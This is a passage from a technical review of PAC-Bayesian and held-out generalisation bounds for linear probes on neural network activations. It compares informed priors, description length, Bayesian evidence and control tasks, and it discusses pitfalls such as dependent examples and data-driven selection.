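Foong and colleagues also explain part of the gap between the bounds by proving that no version of the standard theorem can be tighter on average than the kl form with 2√m removed. When the posterior equals the prior, this expression is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial one. A standard PAC-Bayesian bound is therefore looser on average than the binomial bound even when the divergence is zero.

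Their bounds relied on priors fitted to thousands of similar tasks, which few people training a probe will have. The origin-centred bound does much worse at this scale. With 60 examples, margins of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, its upper limit on the randomised probe's error never falls below 53%, whereas 20 held-out examples with no errors give a limit of 13.9%. If the data are too scarce to hold any out, it seems better to train on everything and say there is no useful guarantee than to report this bound as one.

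Published bounds that are informative with about 100 examples all restrict which choices can depend on the data. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that makes a language model detect hate speech. Their prior on prompts was the probability that a language model assigns to the text given a short description of the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a negative log prior probability of only 17.4 nats. With 160 examples and 90% confidence, the bound was 46.8% and the test error was 11.2%. The best bound without the description was 88.2%, or 73.4% when recalculated for 160 examples. Inverting kl with the winning prompt's figures would have lowered the 46.8% bound to about 37%. A held-out set of 160 examples with the same test error would give a bound of about 15%.

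*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (Kim, Gouk and colleagues, 2025) reports informative bounds from as few as 100 examples for models as large as Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The method leaves the weights of several existing models unchanged and learns only the proportions in which to average them. A similar approach might work for probes. Someone with ten probes from earlier tasks could train a new probe with their ten scores as features. At r = 30, the logarithmic formula for the divergence gives 23 nats in ten dimensions, compared with 450 from r²/2. The approach only helps if some combination of the old probes can do the new task.

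### Centring the prior on an earlier probe

The origin is a poor guess for the weights of a good probe. A probe trained on part of the data gives a better one. An informed prior, centred on that probe's weights, is valid as long as the training errors in the bound come from the rest of the data.

Let ŵ₀ be the direction of a probe trained on the first part, and let the prior be N(ηŵ₀, I), with its mean at distance η from the origin. The posterior is N(rŵ, I), as before. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, the divergence is

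KL(Q‖P) = ½‖rŵ − ηŵ₀‖² = ½(r² + η² − 2rηρ).

The final probe may use all the examples, including those behind the prior, because the theorem allows any posterior.

In the case of 2,000 examples with margins of 0.1, suppose that the first 1,000 determine the prior, that the final probe has a cosine of 0.9 with the earlier one, and that η is fixed at 25 before the second half is examined. At r = 25 the divergence is 62.5 nats, compared with 312.5 from the origin. The randomised probe misclassifies 0.6% of the second 1,000 examples, and the bound on its risk is 8.9%. Searching over r lowers the bound to 8.7%. The bound with the origin-centred prior was 16.0%, even though it used all 2,000 examples.

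A high cosine alone is not evidence that either probe has learned the task. Suppose 2,000 activation vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, their labels are coin flips, and each probe is the sum of yx over its training examples. The probe trained on the first half and the probe trained on all the data have a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, although neither predicts new labels better than chance. The bound is still vacuous because the margins are only 0.022.

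Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor introduced this method for support vector machines in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2006). They tried several values of η and accounted for the choice by adding the logarithm of the number of values to the complexity term. The next table gives their averages over 50 random splits of each dataset. The informed priors used half of the training set and ten values of η.

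| Dataset | Training examples | Bound, prior at the origin | Bound, informed prior | Test error with informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 455 | 33.4% | 30.6% | 7.2% |
| Image segmentation | 1,848 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 5.6% |
| Waveform | 4,000 | 19.8% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| Ringnorm | 5,920 | 21.2% | 10.9% | 2.6% |

The choice of η mattered. With one value of η instead of ten, the informed prior at this split gave a worse bound than the origin-centred prior on all four datasets (39.8% for breast cancer, for example). A user can choose η using only the first part of the data and so avoid the penalty for trying several values, because anything learned from the first part is independent of the second.

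Ambroladze and colleagues also used the bounds to choose the classifiers' settings, but the informed bound's tighter guarantee did not lead to better choices. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains ten times and tests on a different tenth of the data each time, gave classifiers that were at least as accurate on every dataset. On image segmentation, the settings chosen by cross-validation had a test error of 2.4%, compared with 5.6% for those chosen using the informed bound.

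Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors*, made the prior less sensitive to η by stretching it. Their prior has a standard deviation of τ along ŵ₀ and 1 in every other direction, so an error in the distance along ŵ₀ adds little to the divergence. The mean can even stay at the origin. In the example with a cosine of 0.9 and r = 25, a stretched prior centred at the origin with τ = 22.5 gives a divergence of 62.5 nats, the same as the shifted prior with η = 25. So nearly all the benefit comes from knowing the line along which the weights lie. The part of the final weights at right angles to ŵ₀ contributes 59.4 of the 62.5 nats under either prior.

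They also proposed a prior that needs no separate data. Its mean is proportional to the expected value of yx over the whole distribution. Nobody knows this expected value exactly, so the bound uses the average of yx over the training set and adds an allowance for the possible estimation error. When the two classes are equally common, the prior mean points in the same direction as a probe built from the difference of the class means.

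This prior cannot help in the case with 2,000 examples. With activations scaled to length 1, the allowance for estimation error is (2 + √(2 ln 40))/√2,000 = 0.105 per unit of η. Moving the prior by one unit of η brings it closer to the posterior by at most the average margin, 0.1, so the allowance exceeds the gain for every positive η. With margins of 0.1, a gain becomes possible only above about 2,200 examples.

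### When an informed prior becomes a test set

The more data is used to train the prior, the less the posterior has left to learn. García-Pérez and colleagues left informed priors out of their experiments for this reason. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the method becomes equivalent to a more complicated train-test split. In the earlier results they cite, the divergence between the posterior and the prior was negligible, and the posterior was no more accurate than the prior.

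In the example, if the cosine between the earlier and the final probe rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the limit for the randomised probe falls from about 9% to 2.0% at η = r = 33. At 0.99 the two probes are nearly the same and the second 1,000 examples are in effect a test set, so it would be simpler to use them as one. If the earlier probe makes 20 errors on those 1,000 examples, the binomial limit on its risk is 2.9%, while the doubled limit for the final probe is 4.0%. At a cosine of 0.9, the earlier probe would need more than 150 errors before its limit was as high as the final probe's 17.4%.

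Ambroladze and colleagues' results have the same problem. If a classifier trained on half of the Ringnorm training set had the reported test error of 2.6%, a held-out bound computed on the other 2,960 examples would limit its risk to about 3.1%, compared with 10.9% for the bound that uses the informed prior.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared published PAC-Bayesian bounds that use informed priors with the bounds obtained by testing the prior on the remaining data, and found that the two usually match closely. They call the PAC-Bayesian approach in such experiments "an unduly complex way to get test bounds". Tight bounds tend to need a small prior variance, which keeps the posterior very close to the prior.

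A PAC-Bayesian bound can still do more than test its prior. Their counterexample has 500 examples and only two classifiers, one that makes no training errors and one that is wrong half the time. A prior that gives each a probability of one half has an average training error of 25%. The posterior can put all its probability on the classifier with no training errors, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats and a bound of 6.2%. A prior concentrated on a single classifier with 10% training error gives a worse bound, 15.5%, even though its average training error is 10% rather than 25%. As the previous section explained, the prior only needs to give enough probability to good classifiers.

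With 2,000 examples, the bound can match the held-out limit of 3.6% only if the randomised probe makes no training errors and the divergence is at most about 66 nats. In the idealised example, the search ended at 220 nats because noise large enough to reduce the divergence to 66 also caused many errors.

An informed prior can meet the requirement only if the first part of the data already produces probes that work on the second part. The bound then certifies that the probes generalise but does not explain why. The origin-centred prior is better for showing that the geometry of the activations makes a task easy to learn, because it does not use data from the task.

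### An easy task that defeats every prior

Some tasks are easy to learn even though no single prior gives a useful bound for all of them. Livni and Moran (2020) prove this for the simplest linear classifiers in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to n, and a classifier predicts −1 up to some threshold k and +1 above it. Any method that picks a threshold consistent with the training examples needs fewer than 50 examples to reach a risk below 25% with 99% confidence, however large n is.

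A PAC-Bayesian bound depends on n. With a uniform prior over the n thresholds, a posterior that picks one of them has a divergence of ln n nats from the prior. This is 11.1 nats for the 65,536 values of a 16-bit number, and it grows without limit as n increases. Livni and Moran show that no prior can remove this dependence entirely. For any learning algorithm, any number of examples and any N, there is an n and a distribution of labelled inputs for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence exceeds N or the risk exceeds 25%. This holds even if the prior is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

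The proof first finds a large set of inputs on which the algorithm's behaviour depends almost entirely on the order of the examples rather than their values. Ramsey theory, which studies the regular patterns that appear in any sufficiently large structure, implies that such a set exists if n is large enough. An algorithm that learns the task must predict mostly −1 for small inputs and mostly +1 for large ones, so its probability of predicting +1 has to jump somewhere between neighbouring training examples. Moving one example moves the jump, so the posterior can have its jump in very many places, and no single prior can be close to all of these posteriors.

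The order of choices matters because the difficult distribution is constructed for an algorithm that has already been chosen. If the input distribution is known in advance, one can choose a small set of thresholds that covers it well, use an algorithm that picks from this set, and obtain a good bound that does not depend on n.

For probes, Livni and Moran's result matters more in principle than in practice, because the growth it guarantees is extremely slow. The formula takes the logarithm of n as many times as there are training examples. A Gaussian prior can also give a small divergence for a threshold if its variance is well chosen. Suppose the only inputs are 1,000, with label −1, and 1,001, with label +1. With an appended constant of 1,000, the widest possible margins are about 1/4,000, and r = 12,000 keeps the randomised classifier's error near 0.1%. The divergence is 72 million nats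 if the prior and posterior have equal variances, but only 18 with the best prior variance, because the problem has just two dimensions. In thousands of dimensions, choosing the best variance reduces the divergence much less, and narrow margins are far more likely than Livni and Moran's effect to make the bound vacuous.

### Certificates for language-model judges

Two papers from 2026 obtained much tighter guarantees by certifying something other than a noisy linear probe. Lamb and colleagues took five existing safety judges, language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and adapted them to four benchmarks of 792 to 300,567 examples each.

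The prior in this work gives more probability to adaptations with short descriptions. An adaptation that takes B bits to write down adds about B ln 2 nats to the divergence, plus a little for encoding its length. The most compact method learns as little as one number per layer, rounds each to two bits, and stores a single scale for all of them. For a judge with 32 layers, this takes 80 bits and gives a divergence of about 63 nats. That is less than a third of the 220 nats in the idealised probe example, even though the judge has eight billion weights. With 792 examples and no training errors, a divergence of 63 nats would limit the risk to 8.4%.

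On BeaverTails, the largest benchmark, the certificates for classification error were between 16.9% and 22.6%. With 300,567 examples, a divergence of 63 nats adds less than one percentage point to the bound, so these values mostly reflect the judges' actual errors. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, produced descriptions of 0.8 to 28 million bits and a vacuous bound in every case. However, its judges were more accurate than the compact ones, whose test error on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher.

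These certificates apply to the fixed judge without randomising it or doubling the bound, and all the labelled data can be used for both training and certification. Whether this is better than using a held-out set depends on the amount of data. On BeaverTails, a test set of one fifth of the examples would have a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, and the judge could keep its more accurate LoRA adaptation. The case for compression is stronger on the benchmark with 792 examples, where holding out labels would be a noticeable loss.

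Compression does not help an ordinary probe in the same way. Storing only the sign of each of 4,096 weights takes 4,096 bits, or 2,839 nats, which gives an upper bound of 76% on the error rate with 2,000 examples and no training errors. Adapting the judges takes only 32 numbers because they could already do most of the task.

### Certificates from held-out probes

Göring and colleagues use a bound with no divergence term. Their probe, which has no weights to train, uses the activations in a network's last hidden layer to classify each new example by a majority vote among its nearest neighbours in a set of labelled examples. In their simplest setting, the network is pretrained on other data and they calculate the bound from a held-out fifth of the labelled images.

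With DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, the certified error was 1.4% on CIFAR-10 (measured error 0.9%), 12.1% on CIFAR-100 (10.4%) and 23.1% on ImageNet (20.9%). The bounds are tight because roughly 10,000 images were held out for testing. Any classifier that stayed fixed during testing would have an equally narrow gap between certified and measured error, so a linear probe on the same activations could have the same kind of certificate.

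Göring and colleagues also certify networks trained from scratch on the target task. The same data must both train and test the network, so they leave out one fold of the examples at a time and sum three upper bounds. The first is on the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier, the second on how often it disagrees with the network trained without the fold, and the third on how often that network disagrees with the one trained on everything. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the total was 12.4% and the test error was 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, they were 44.6% and 19.4%.

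One experiment suggests why bounds based on weight noise are often loose. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to all the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reduced the accuracy of the network's own output to 67%, while the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier was still 84%. The final linear layer was consistently the more fragile part, and a linear probe is the same type of layer.

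The third limit is useful for linear probes because it addresses the main objection to holding data out, which is that the held-out labels are lost to training. Measuring disagreement between two probes requires no labels, and unlabelled activations are easy to collect. Suppose someone trains a probe on 1,600 examples, finds 8 errors on the other 400, and then trains the final probe on all 2,000. The two probes disagree on 50 of 10,000 fresh unlabelled activations. The final probe can be wrong only where the first one is wrong or the two disagree. Splitting δ = 0.05 equally gives limits of 3.9% on the first probe's risk and 0.7% on the rate of disagreement. The final probe's risk is therefore at most 4.6% with 95% confidence, compared with 31.9% from the origin-centred bound.

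## Using the complexity term to compare layers and representations

A bound too loose to certify a probe can still be useful for comparing layers. If two layers both allow accurate probes, but the divergence is 70 nats for one and 200 for the other, the labels are easier to read from the first. Researchers have used this idea to rank layers, models and types of probe. As in Jiang and colleagues' study of image networks, the bounds used for a ranking can be loose, but they must all use the same prior and scale.

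### Control tasks

Accuracy often distinguishes poorly between representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model with a word embedding layer (layer 0) and two contextual layers (layers 1 and 2). They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had in English news text. For comparison, they created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

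| Probe on layer 1 | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags but differ greatly in how well they memorise. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on layer 2 (96.6%) than on layer 1, but had higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on layer 1 because they can identify the word more easily there, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy even with an untrained network on top of ELMo's embeddings.

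*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the same kind of control task for part-of-speech probes by giving each distinct word in the dataset a random tag.

### Description length

Selectivity needs a second set of labels and a second probe. Description length measures the effort of fitting the real labels directly. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the m activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover them. Without a model, m balanced two-class labels take m bits. With a probe that gives the correct label of example i a probability p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ), that label takes log₂(1/p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ)) bits. But Bob does not know the probe, so Alice has to pay for its weights as well. If they agree on a prior P in advance and Alice uses a posterior Q, the total is

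L(Q) = KL(Q‖P)/ln 2 + E_Q[ Σᵢ log₂(1/p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ)) ].

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduced this formula, known as the variational code, to probing. Its two terms are the divergence, in bits, and the average training loss, which are also the main terms in a PAC-Bayesian bound. The weights take fewer bits to send when Q is noisier, because the receiver needs them less precisely.

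However, the loss in the description length L(Q) is log loss (cross-entropy) instead of the error rate, so it depends on the length of w and has no upper limit. L(Q) is the number of bits for one set of labels. It has no failure probability δ and does not bound the error on new examples. The description length does allow more freedom in choosing the prior P, which can depend on the activations because Bob has them. Centring or whitening with the training activations is therefore legitimate, even though it breaks the PAC-Bayesian proof.

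If the prior also meets the PAC-Bayesian conditions, a code can be converted into a bound. When a draw from Q misclassifies an example, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so encoding that label takes at least one bit. The training error of the randomised probe is therefore at most the number of data bits divided by m. If a probe encodes 2,000 labels with 150 bits for the weights and 100 for the data, the training error is at most 5%, the divergence is 104 nats, and the kl form with δ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 15.6% on the risk.

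A short code is also evidence that the labels are related to the activations. If the labels were fair coin flips unrelated to the activations, the chance that any posterior saves k bits or more over the m-bit code would be at most 2⁻ᵏ. This follows from Markov's inequality, because the probabilities that a probe assigns to all 2ᵐ label sequences add up to 1. The 250-bit code above saves 1,750 bits, so the labels are certainly related to the activations. In general, though, labels can be related to activations too weakly for a probe to be accurate.

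Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with 950,028 training tokens and a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives accuracy and variational code length, first for the real tags and then for the random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random | Thousands of bits, real / random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
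| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet it needed a much longer code for the random tags. Code length ranked the two tag sets as expected on this layer in all ten probe settings tested, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight. Code length was also more stable across random seeds. With the default probe settings, changing the seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2.

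Layer 1 has the shorter code length, whereas layer 2 has the higher selectivity. The two studies do not really contradict each other, because selectivity subtracts a control score. Subtracting the code length for real tags from that for random tags gives 385 for layer 1 and 509 for layer 2, so layer 2 again comes out ahead. The choice of layer therefore depends on whether difficulty in memorising words should count in a layer's favour. There seems to be little reason to count it if the goal is to predict the real labels.

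These figures were computed with a prior designed to remove unneeded units, not an origin-centred Gaussian, so they are not directly comparable with r²/2. They also can't serve as guarantees, because tokens from the same sentence are not independent.

Voita and Titov also used an online code, which never sends any weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, she and the receiver both train a probe on them, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out. Each block serves as a small held-out test, so probes that learn from few examples get shorter codes. Online code lengths were close to the variational ones, at 96,000 bits for real tags on layer 1 and 115,000 on layer 2.

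The agreement is not guaranteed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which implements description-length probes, cites a finding by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier that variational codes are often loose and online codes much tighter. The online code also needs only ordinary training, so it looks like the better default for ranking layers. The variational code is more useful for anyone who also wants the divergence.

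### Bayesian evidence

The best possible variational code has a simple form. Minimising L(Q) over all posteriors gives −log₂ Z, where

Z = E_P[ Πᵢ p_w(yᵢ|xᵢ) ]

is the Bayesian evidence, the probability of the observed labels when the weights come from the prior. A Gaussian posterior generally gives a longer code, because it can only approximate the optimal one. The evidence is also the product of the probabilities of each label given all earlier ones. A Bayesian who encoded labels one at a time would therefore need exactly −log₂ Z bits, which is why online and variational codes can agree.

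Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, ranked representations by evidence on 28 language tasks. Their probes had zero, one or two hidden layers and a Gaussian prior centred at the origin. For each representation, they chose the combination of depth and prior variance with the highest approximate evidence. Random vectors never beat pretrained representations. However, fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context, beat the language model BERT at predicting tense, and on every word-level task in Turkish.

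Linear probes could still overfit. On German parts of speech, a linear probe on BERT with too little weight decay had a large gap between training and test loss, and lower evidence. The evidence can also favour a linear probe while hardly favouring the representation over random vectors. This happened for every representation on two sentence-level tasks, where the probes were probably just predicting the most common class.

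Choosing the prior variance using the labels makes the reported evidence slightly too high. For the grid of about 220 variances in "Choosing the prior variance", the correction is only about 8 bits. Immer and colleagues also tried a separate variance for each weight, which drove many weights to zero. The correction could then be thousands of bits, so those scores would be a poor basis for comparing a small layer with a large one.

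### Ranking pretrained vision models

The scores from PACTran, introduced at the start as rankings without a guarantee, apply the same idea to a practical choice: which pretrained model to fine-tune. Ding and colleagues fit a linear classifier to each model's features using a few labelled examples. With K classes, d features and average training loss L̂(w), the Gaussian version of the score is

L̂(w) + ‖w‖²/(2λσ_P²) + (Kd/2λ) ln(σ_P²/s²).

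Here s is the posterior standard deviation and λ sets the weight of the divergence. The last term is large when the loss curves sharply around w, because even a little noise in the weights then raises the loss substantially.

The comparison covered 16 image models on nine tasks, with an average of 2, 5 or 10 examples per class and at least 20 examples in total. The table gives the average Kendall rank correlation between each score and the error after fine-tuning.

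| Score | 2 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian PACTran, fixed settings | 0.654 | 0.641 |
| Same type of classifier, without the last term | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| Error on a held-out half of the examples | 0.374 | 0.480 |

PACTran's advantage over held-out error came mostly from tasks with few classes, where half of the examples were too few for a reliable test. With more than 100 classes and 10 examples per class, held-out error did better, at 0.835 against 0.778. PACTran's advantage was also smaller on visual question answering. With 200 examples, PACTran scored 0.582 across 108 models, against 0.528 for held-out error.

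The number of features alone had a correlation of 0.481 on the nine image tasks, a higher correlation than most of the competing scores had, because models with more features tended to be better. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on ten models with 2,048 features each, and the Gaussian score still did best.

A score can rank models well and still be far from a guarantee. Their fixed settings make λ equal to md/10, or about 205 times the number of examples when d is 2,048, so the score gives the divergence only about 1/205 of the weight it would have with λ = m. The score also omits a constant that depends on λ and therefore differs between models with different numbers of features. This is harmless if the goal is to choose a model and fine-tuning will test the choice.

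### Why raw weight norms mislead

Training a probe on each layer and comparing ‖w‖ is simpler, but it fails when the layers' activations have different lengths. Suppose the activations in layer B are exactly ten times those in layer A. A probe on B then makes the same predictions as a probe on A with weights one tenth as long, so ‖w‖² is 100 times smaller although the layers contain the same information. Using the same weight decay on both layers does not solve the problem, because the penalty is effectively 100 times weaker on B and training produces a different probe.

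The same problem affects description length and evidence if σ_P is the same for every layer. Choosing each layer's prior variance to maximise its evidence removes the problem, because a prior with standard deviation σ_P on B gives the same predictions as one with standard deviation 10σ_P on A. Rescaling a layer does not change the ratio r or the normalised margins, but the layers still need to be centred in the same way.

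Even r is not enough to compare layers if their probes make different numbers of errors. Suppose every example on layer A has a margin of 0.1, while on layer B 95% of examples have a margin of 0.2 and the other 5% have −0.2. The table gives the divergence needed to reach a given training error with the randomised probe.

| Training error allowed | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 nats | 12 nats |
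| 10% | 82 nats | 32 nats |
| 6% | 121 nats | 65 nats |
| 2% | 211 nats | impossible |

Which layer is better depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the best bound on the randomised probe's risk is 16.0% for A and 14.5% for B. With 20,000 examples, it is about 3% for A and 8% for B. A useful report would therefore give the whole curve of training error against r²/2, using the same examples and centring method for every layer. If there is room for only one number, the best kl bound at a stated m is more informative than ‖w‖ or r.

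### The dispute over probe complexity

Not everyone agrees that complexity should count against a probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T|R) is what remains once the representation is known. A probe's expected log loss on new examples can't be lower than H(T|R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower limit on the mutual information. The most accurate estimate comes from the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is. On this view, asking whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task is a false choice.

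They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of words and their tags, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that if every sentence has distinct activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. This is awkward for their argument, because a perfect probe would then reveal something about the language but nothing about the network. They accept that a network may make information easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but do not offer one.

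Such a definition matters because, in their experiments, even probes chosen without regard to complexity were limited by how hard the information was to extract. They trained 50 deep probes per estimate in eleven languages and kept the best. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information than fastText's context-free word vectors. But the part-of-speech estimates favoured BERT in only five languages, because the probes had too little data to extract everything.

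Voita and Titov use description length because they argue that a good representation must contain the information and also let a simple model predict the labels. Pimentel and colleagues want to minimise the log loss. The two positions converge as data accumulate, because the description length of the weights is spread over more labels. A divergence of 220 nats adds 0.16 bits per label with 2,000 labels, but only 0.0003 with a million. With unlimited data, only the log loss remains. With a few thousand labels, complexity matters because it determines how much of the information a probe can learn to extract.

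In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep the probes that no other probe beats on both. Penalising complexity too heavily produced absurd results in their experiments, because the simplest probes did better with a code for the word's identity than with BERT. Word identity is the most useful single clue for the tasks they tested. They recommend harder tasks, such as working out the full grammatical structure of a sentence, where BERT had a large advantage over representations without context.

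*Pareto Probing* also warns that anyone using description length can "hack" the prior to favour a chosen probe. An origin-centred Gaussian leaves less room for this, but it does not remove the problem, since multiplying one feature by 100 makes any probe that relies on it look simpler. The prior therefore needs a justification that does not come from the results. (The paper treats a Gaussian prior as a penalty on the squared sum of a weight matrix's singular values. It is actually a penalty on the sum of their squares. The two agree for a probe with one weight vector, but not in general for a probe with several classes.)

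Other replies concern the controls. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends selecting probes with a control rather than log loss alone, and argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes used a randomly initialised model. So control accuracy depends on both the representation and the probe, and a difference in selectivity between two layers can come from either.

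### How much data a comparison needs

Small differences between layers may be noise. Zhu and colleagues propose running a small pilot study, then finding the number of training examples at which a generalisation bound falls to half the observed difference in accuracy. If the score is selectivity, which is the difference between two accuracies, the margin of error doubles, so the same formula requires four times as much data.

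One comparison was between BERT and a version damaged by training on scrambled text. A pilot difference of 13 percentage points led to a recommendation of 22,263 training examples, but 1,024 training and 256 test examples were enough to detect the difference reliably. *OOD-Probe* (2022) used the same method and obtained a recommendation of 230,000 to 270,000 examples for a margin of two percentage points, although most of its probes stopped improving with far fewer.

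These recommendations rely on the miscount of possible probes described in "What a probe bound promises". With the correct count, the formula would give about 7.9 million examples for the BERT comparison instead of 22,263. The published numbers were sufficient in the experiments, but the bound does not justify them.

A paired test on held-out examples is a better basis for planning. Zhu and colleagues checked their recommendations with McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the examples that one probe classifies correctly and the other does not. If two probes disagree on 10% of examples and their accuracies differ by three points, about 870 test examples give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

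### Fitting, predicting and being used

A low training error shows that a probe fits its labels, and a short code shows that it does so without memorising them one by one. Showing that the probe will predict well on new examples requires a valid bound or a held-out test, but neither establishes that the network uses the information.

A probe's complexity term does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. If a layer has an extra coordinate that is a large positive number for one class and a large negative number for the other, a linear probe can have wide margins, a small divergence and a very low error rate. But if that coordinate has no connections to later layers, it has no effect on the network's output. Conversely, if a label is the sign of the product of two independent, symmetric coordinates, no linear probe through the origin can do better than chance, yet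 later layers could compute the product and rely on it.

Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing its activations. Zhu and colleagues mention amnesic probing, which removes information about the property by repeatedly projecting out the directions that linear probes find. If the network's predictions then change much more than after removing the same number of random directions, the network probably relied on something in the removed directions. That could still be a different property that shares those directions, so the most convincing experiments also check which predictions change.

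## When the bound does not cover the probe in use

A correctly calculated bound can still give little information about the probe in use. The theorem assumes independent examples from one distribution, and it bounds only the rate at which the probe disagrees with the supplied labels. It makes sense to check for dependence between examples first, because dependence can invalidate the bound. The next things to check are, in order, selection, the metric, the labels, and how the data the probe is used on differs from its training data, which is the largest gap in practice.

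### Dependent examples

If each token contributes one vector, 100 texts can easily supply 2,000 training activations. Activations from the same text resemble each other and usually share a label, so these are not 2,000 independent examples.

The bound can fail badly, as an example with random labels shows. Suppose that each of 100 texts supplies 20 identical activation vectors, that vectors from different texts are orthogonal, and that a coin flip decides each text's label. As in the earlier examples with orthogonal activations, a probe whose weight vector is the sum of yx over the training examples classifies all of them correctly, here with margins of 1/√100 = 0.1. With m = 2,000, these margins give the same 16.0% bound as the idealised example, but the true risk on new texts is 50%.

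With the correct count, m = 100, the bound on the randomised probe's risk is lowest near r = 4, where it is 61%. If the margins remained at 0.1, it would take about 220 texts to bring the bound below 50%.

The proof fails at the binomial step. If the probe always gets either all 20 activations from a text right or all 20 wrong, the number of errors is 20 times a binomial count from 100 texts, so it varies far more than a binomial count from 2,000 examples.

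One can apply the bound without discarding activations by averaging the errors within each text, which gives each text a loss between 0 and 1, and setting m to the number of texts. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* proves a version of the theorem for any loss in this range. The result bounds the average error rate over texts, with each text counting equally.

The right unit to count for m depends on the claim. If 2,000 statements come from 20 templates and the probe will be used only on new statements from those templates, it can make sense to count statements. If it will be used on new templates, m is 20. Many of the test conversations in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) come in pairs that share a user's message and differ in the reply, so each pair should count once.

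Artificial copies are another source of dependence. Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o-mini to write new spam messages from between one and ten real ones. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, and some of the generated messages were very similar. Such copies can help train w, but they should not increase m.

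A simple check is to measure the probe's error twice, once with activations split at random and once with all activations from each text kept on the same side of the split. A much higher error in the second case means the probe relies partly on features that identify individual texts.

### Choices made with the data

The penalty strength, random seed, decision threshold and number of training steps affect only the posterior, so they need no correction, but the choice of layer does. With 40 layers to choose from, giving each a failure probability of δ/40 adds ln 40, or about 3.7 nats, which raises the limit from 16.0% to 16.1% in the idealised example with 2,000 examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim also compared four ways of combining activations over positions. Crossing these with 40 layers gives 160 options and brings the added term to 5.1 nats, which is still negligible.

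No such formula covers repeated changes to the dataset. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, removes the examples it misclassifies on the grounds that they look ambiguous, and trains again. The margins widen and the bound falls, but whether an example stays in the dataset now depends on all the others, and nobody has listed the alternatives a correction would have to cover. The safest remedy is to settle the inclusion rules using a pilot batch and compute the bound on examples collected afterwards.

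If a filter is fixed in advance and applied to each example separately, the theorem still holds, but only for the population of examples that pass the filter. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only messages that the language model could correctly classify as spam or not spam, because they wanted to detect a concept that the model had learned. A bound computed on such data would not cover the messages that the model misclassifies. If a filter keeps 80% of examples and the bound on their risk is 10%, the risk on all examples could be as high as 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%. Reports should therefore give the fraction of examples that the filter removed.

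Rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with labels replaced by coin flips, one per independent unit, catches both miscounted examples and uncorrected selection. The true risk of every probe is then exactly 50%, so a valid bound falls below 50% in at most a fraction δ of runs. If it does so more often, the procedure contains a mistake. The test can't detect decisions that people made by hand.

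### Error rates, rankings and false alarms

The bound in this form does not limit the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which papers on probes often report. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The bound also does not limit recall, the share of positive examples detected, at a fixed false-positive rate such as 1%, which these papers may also report.

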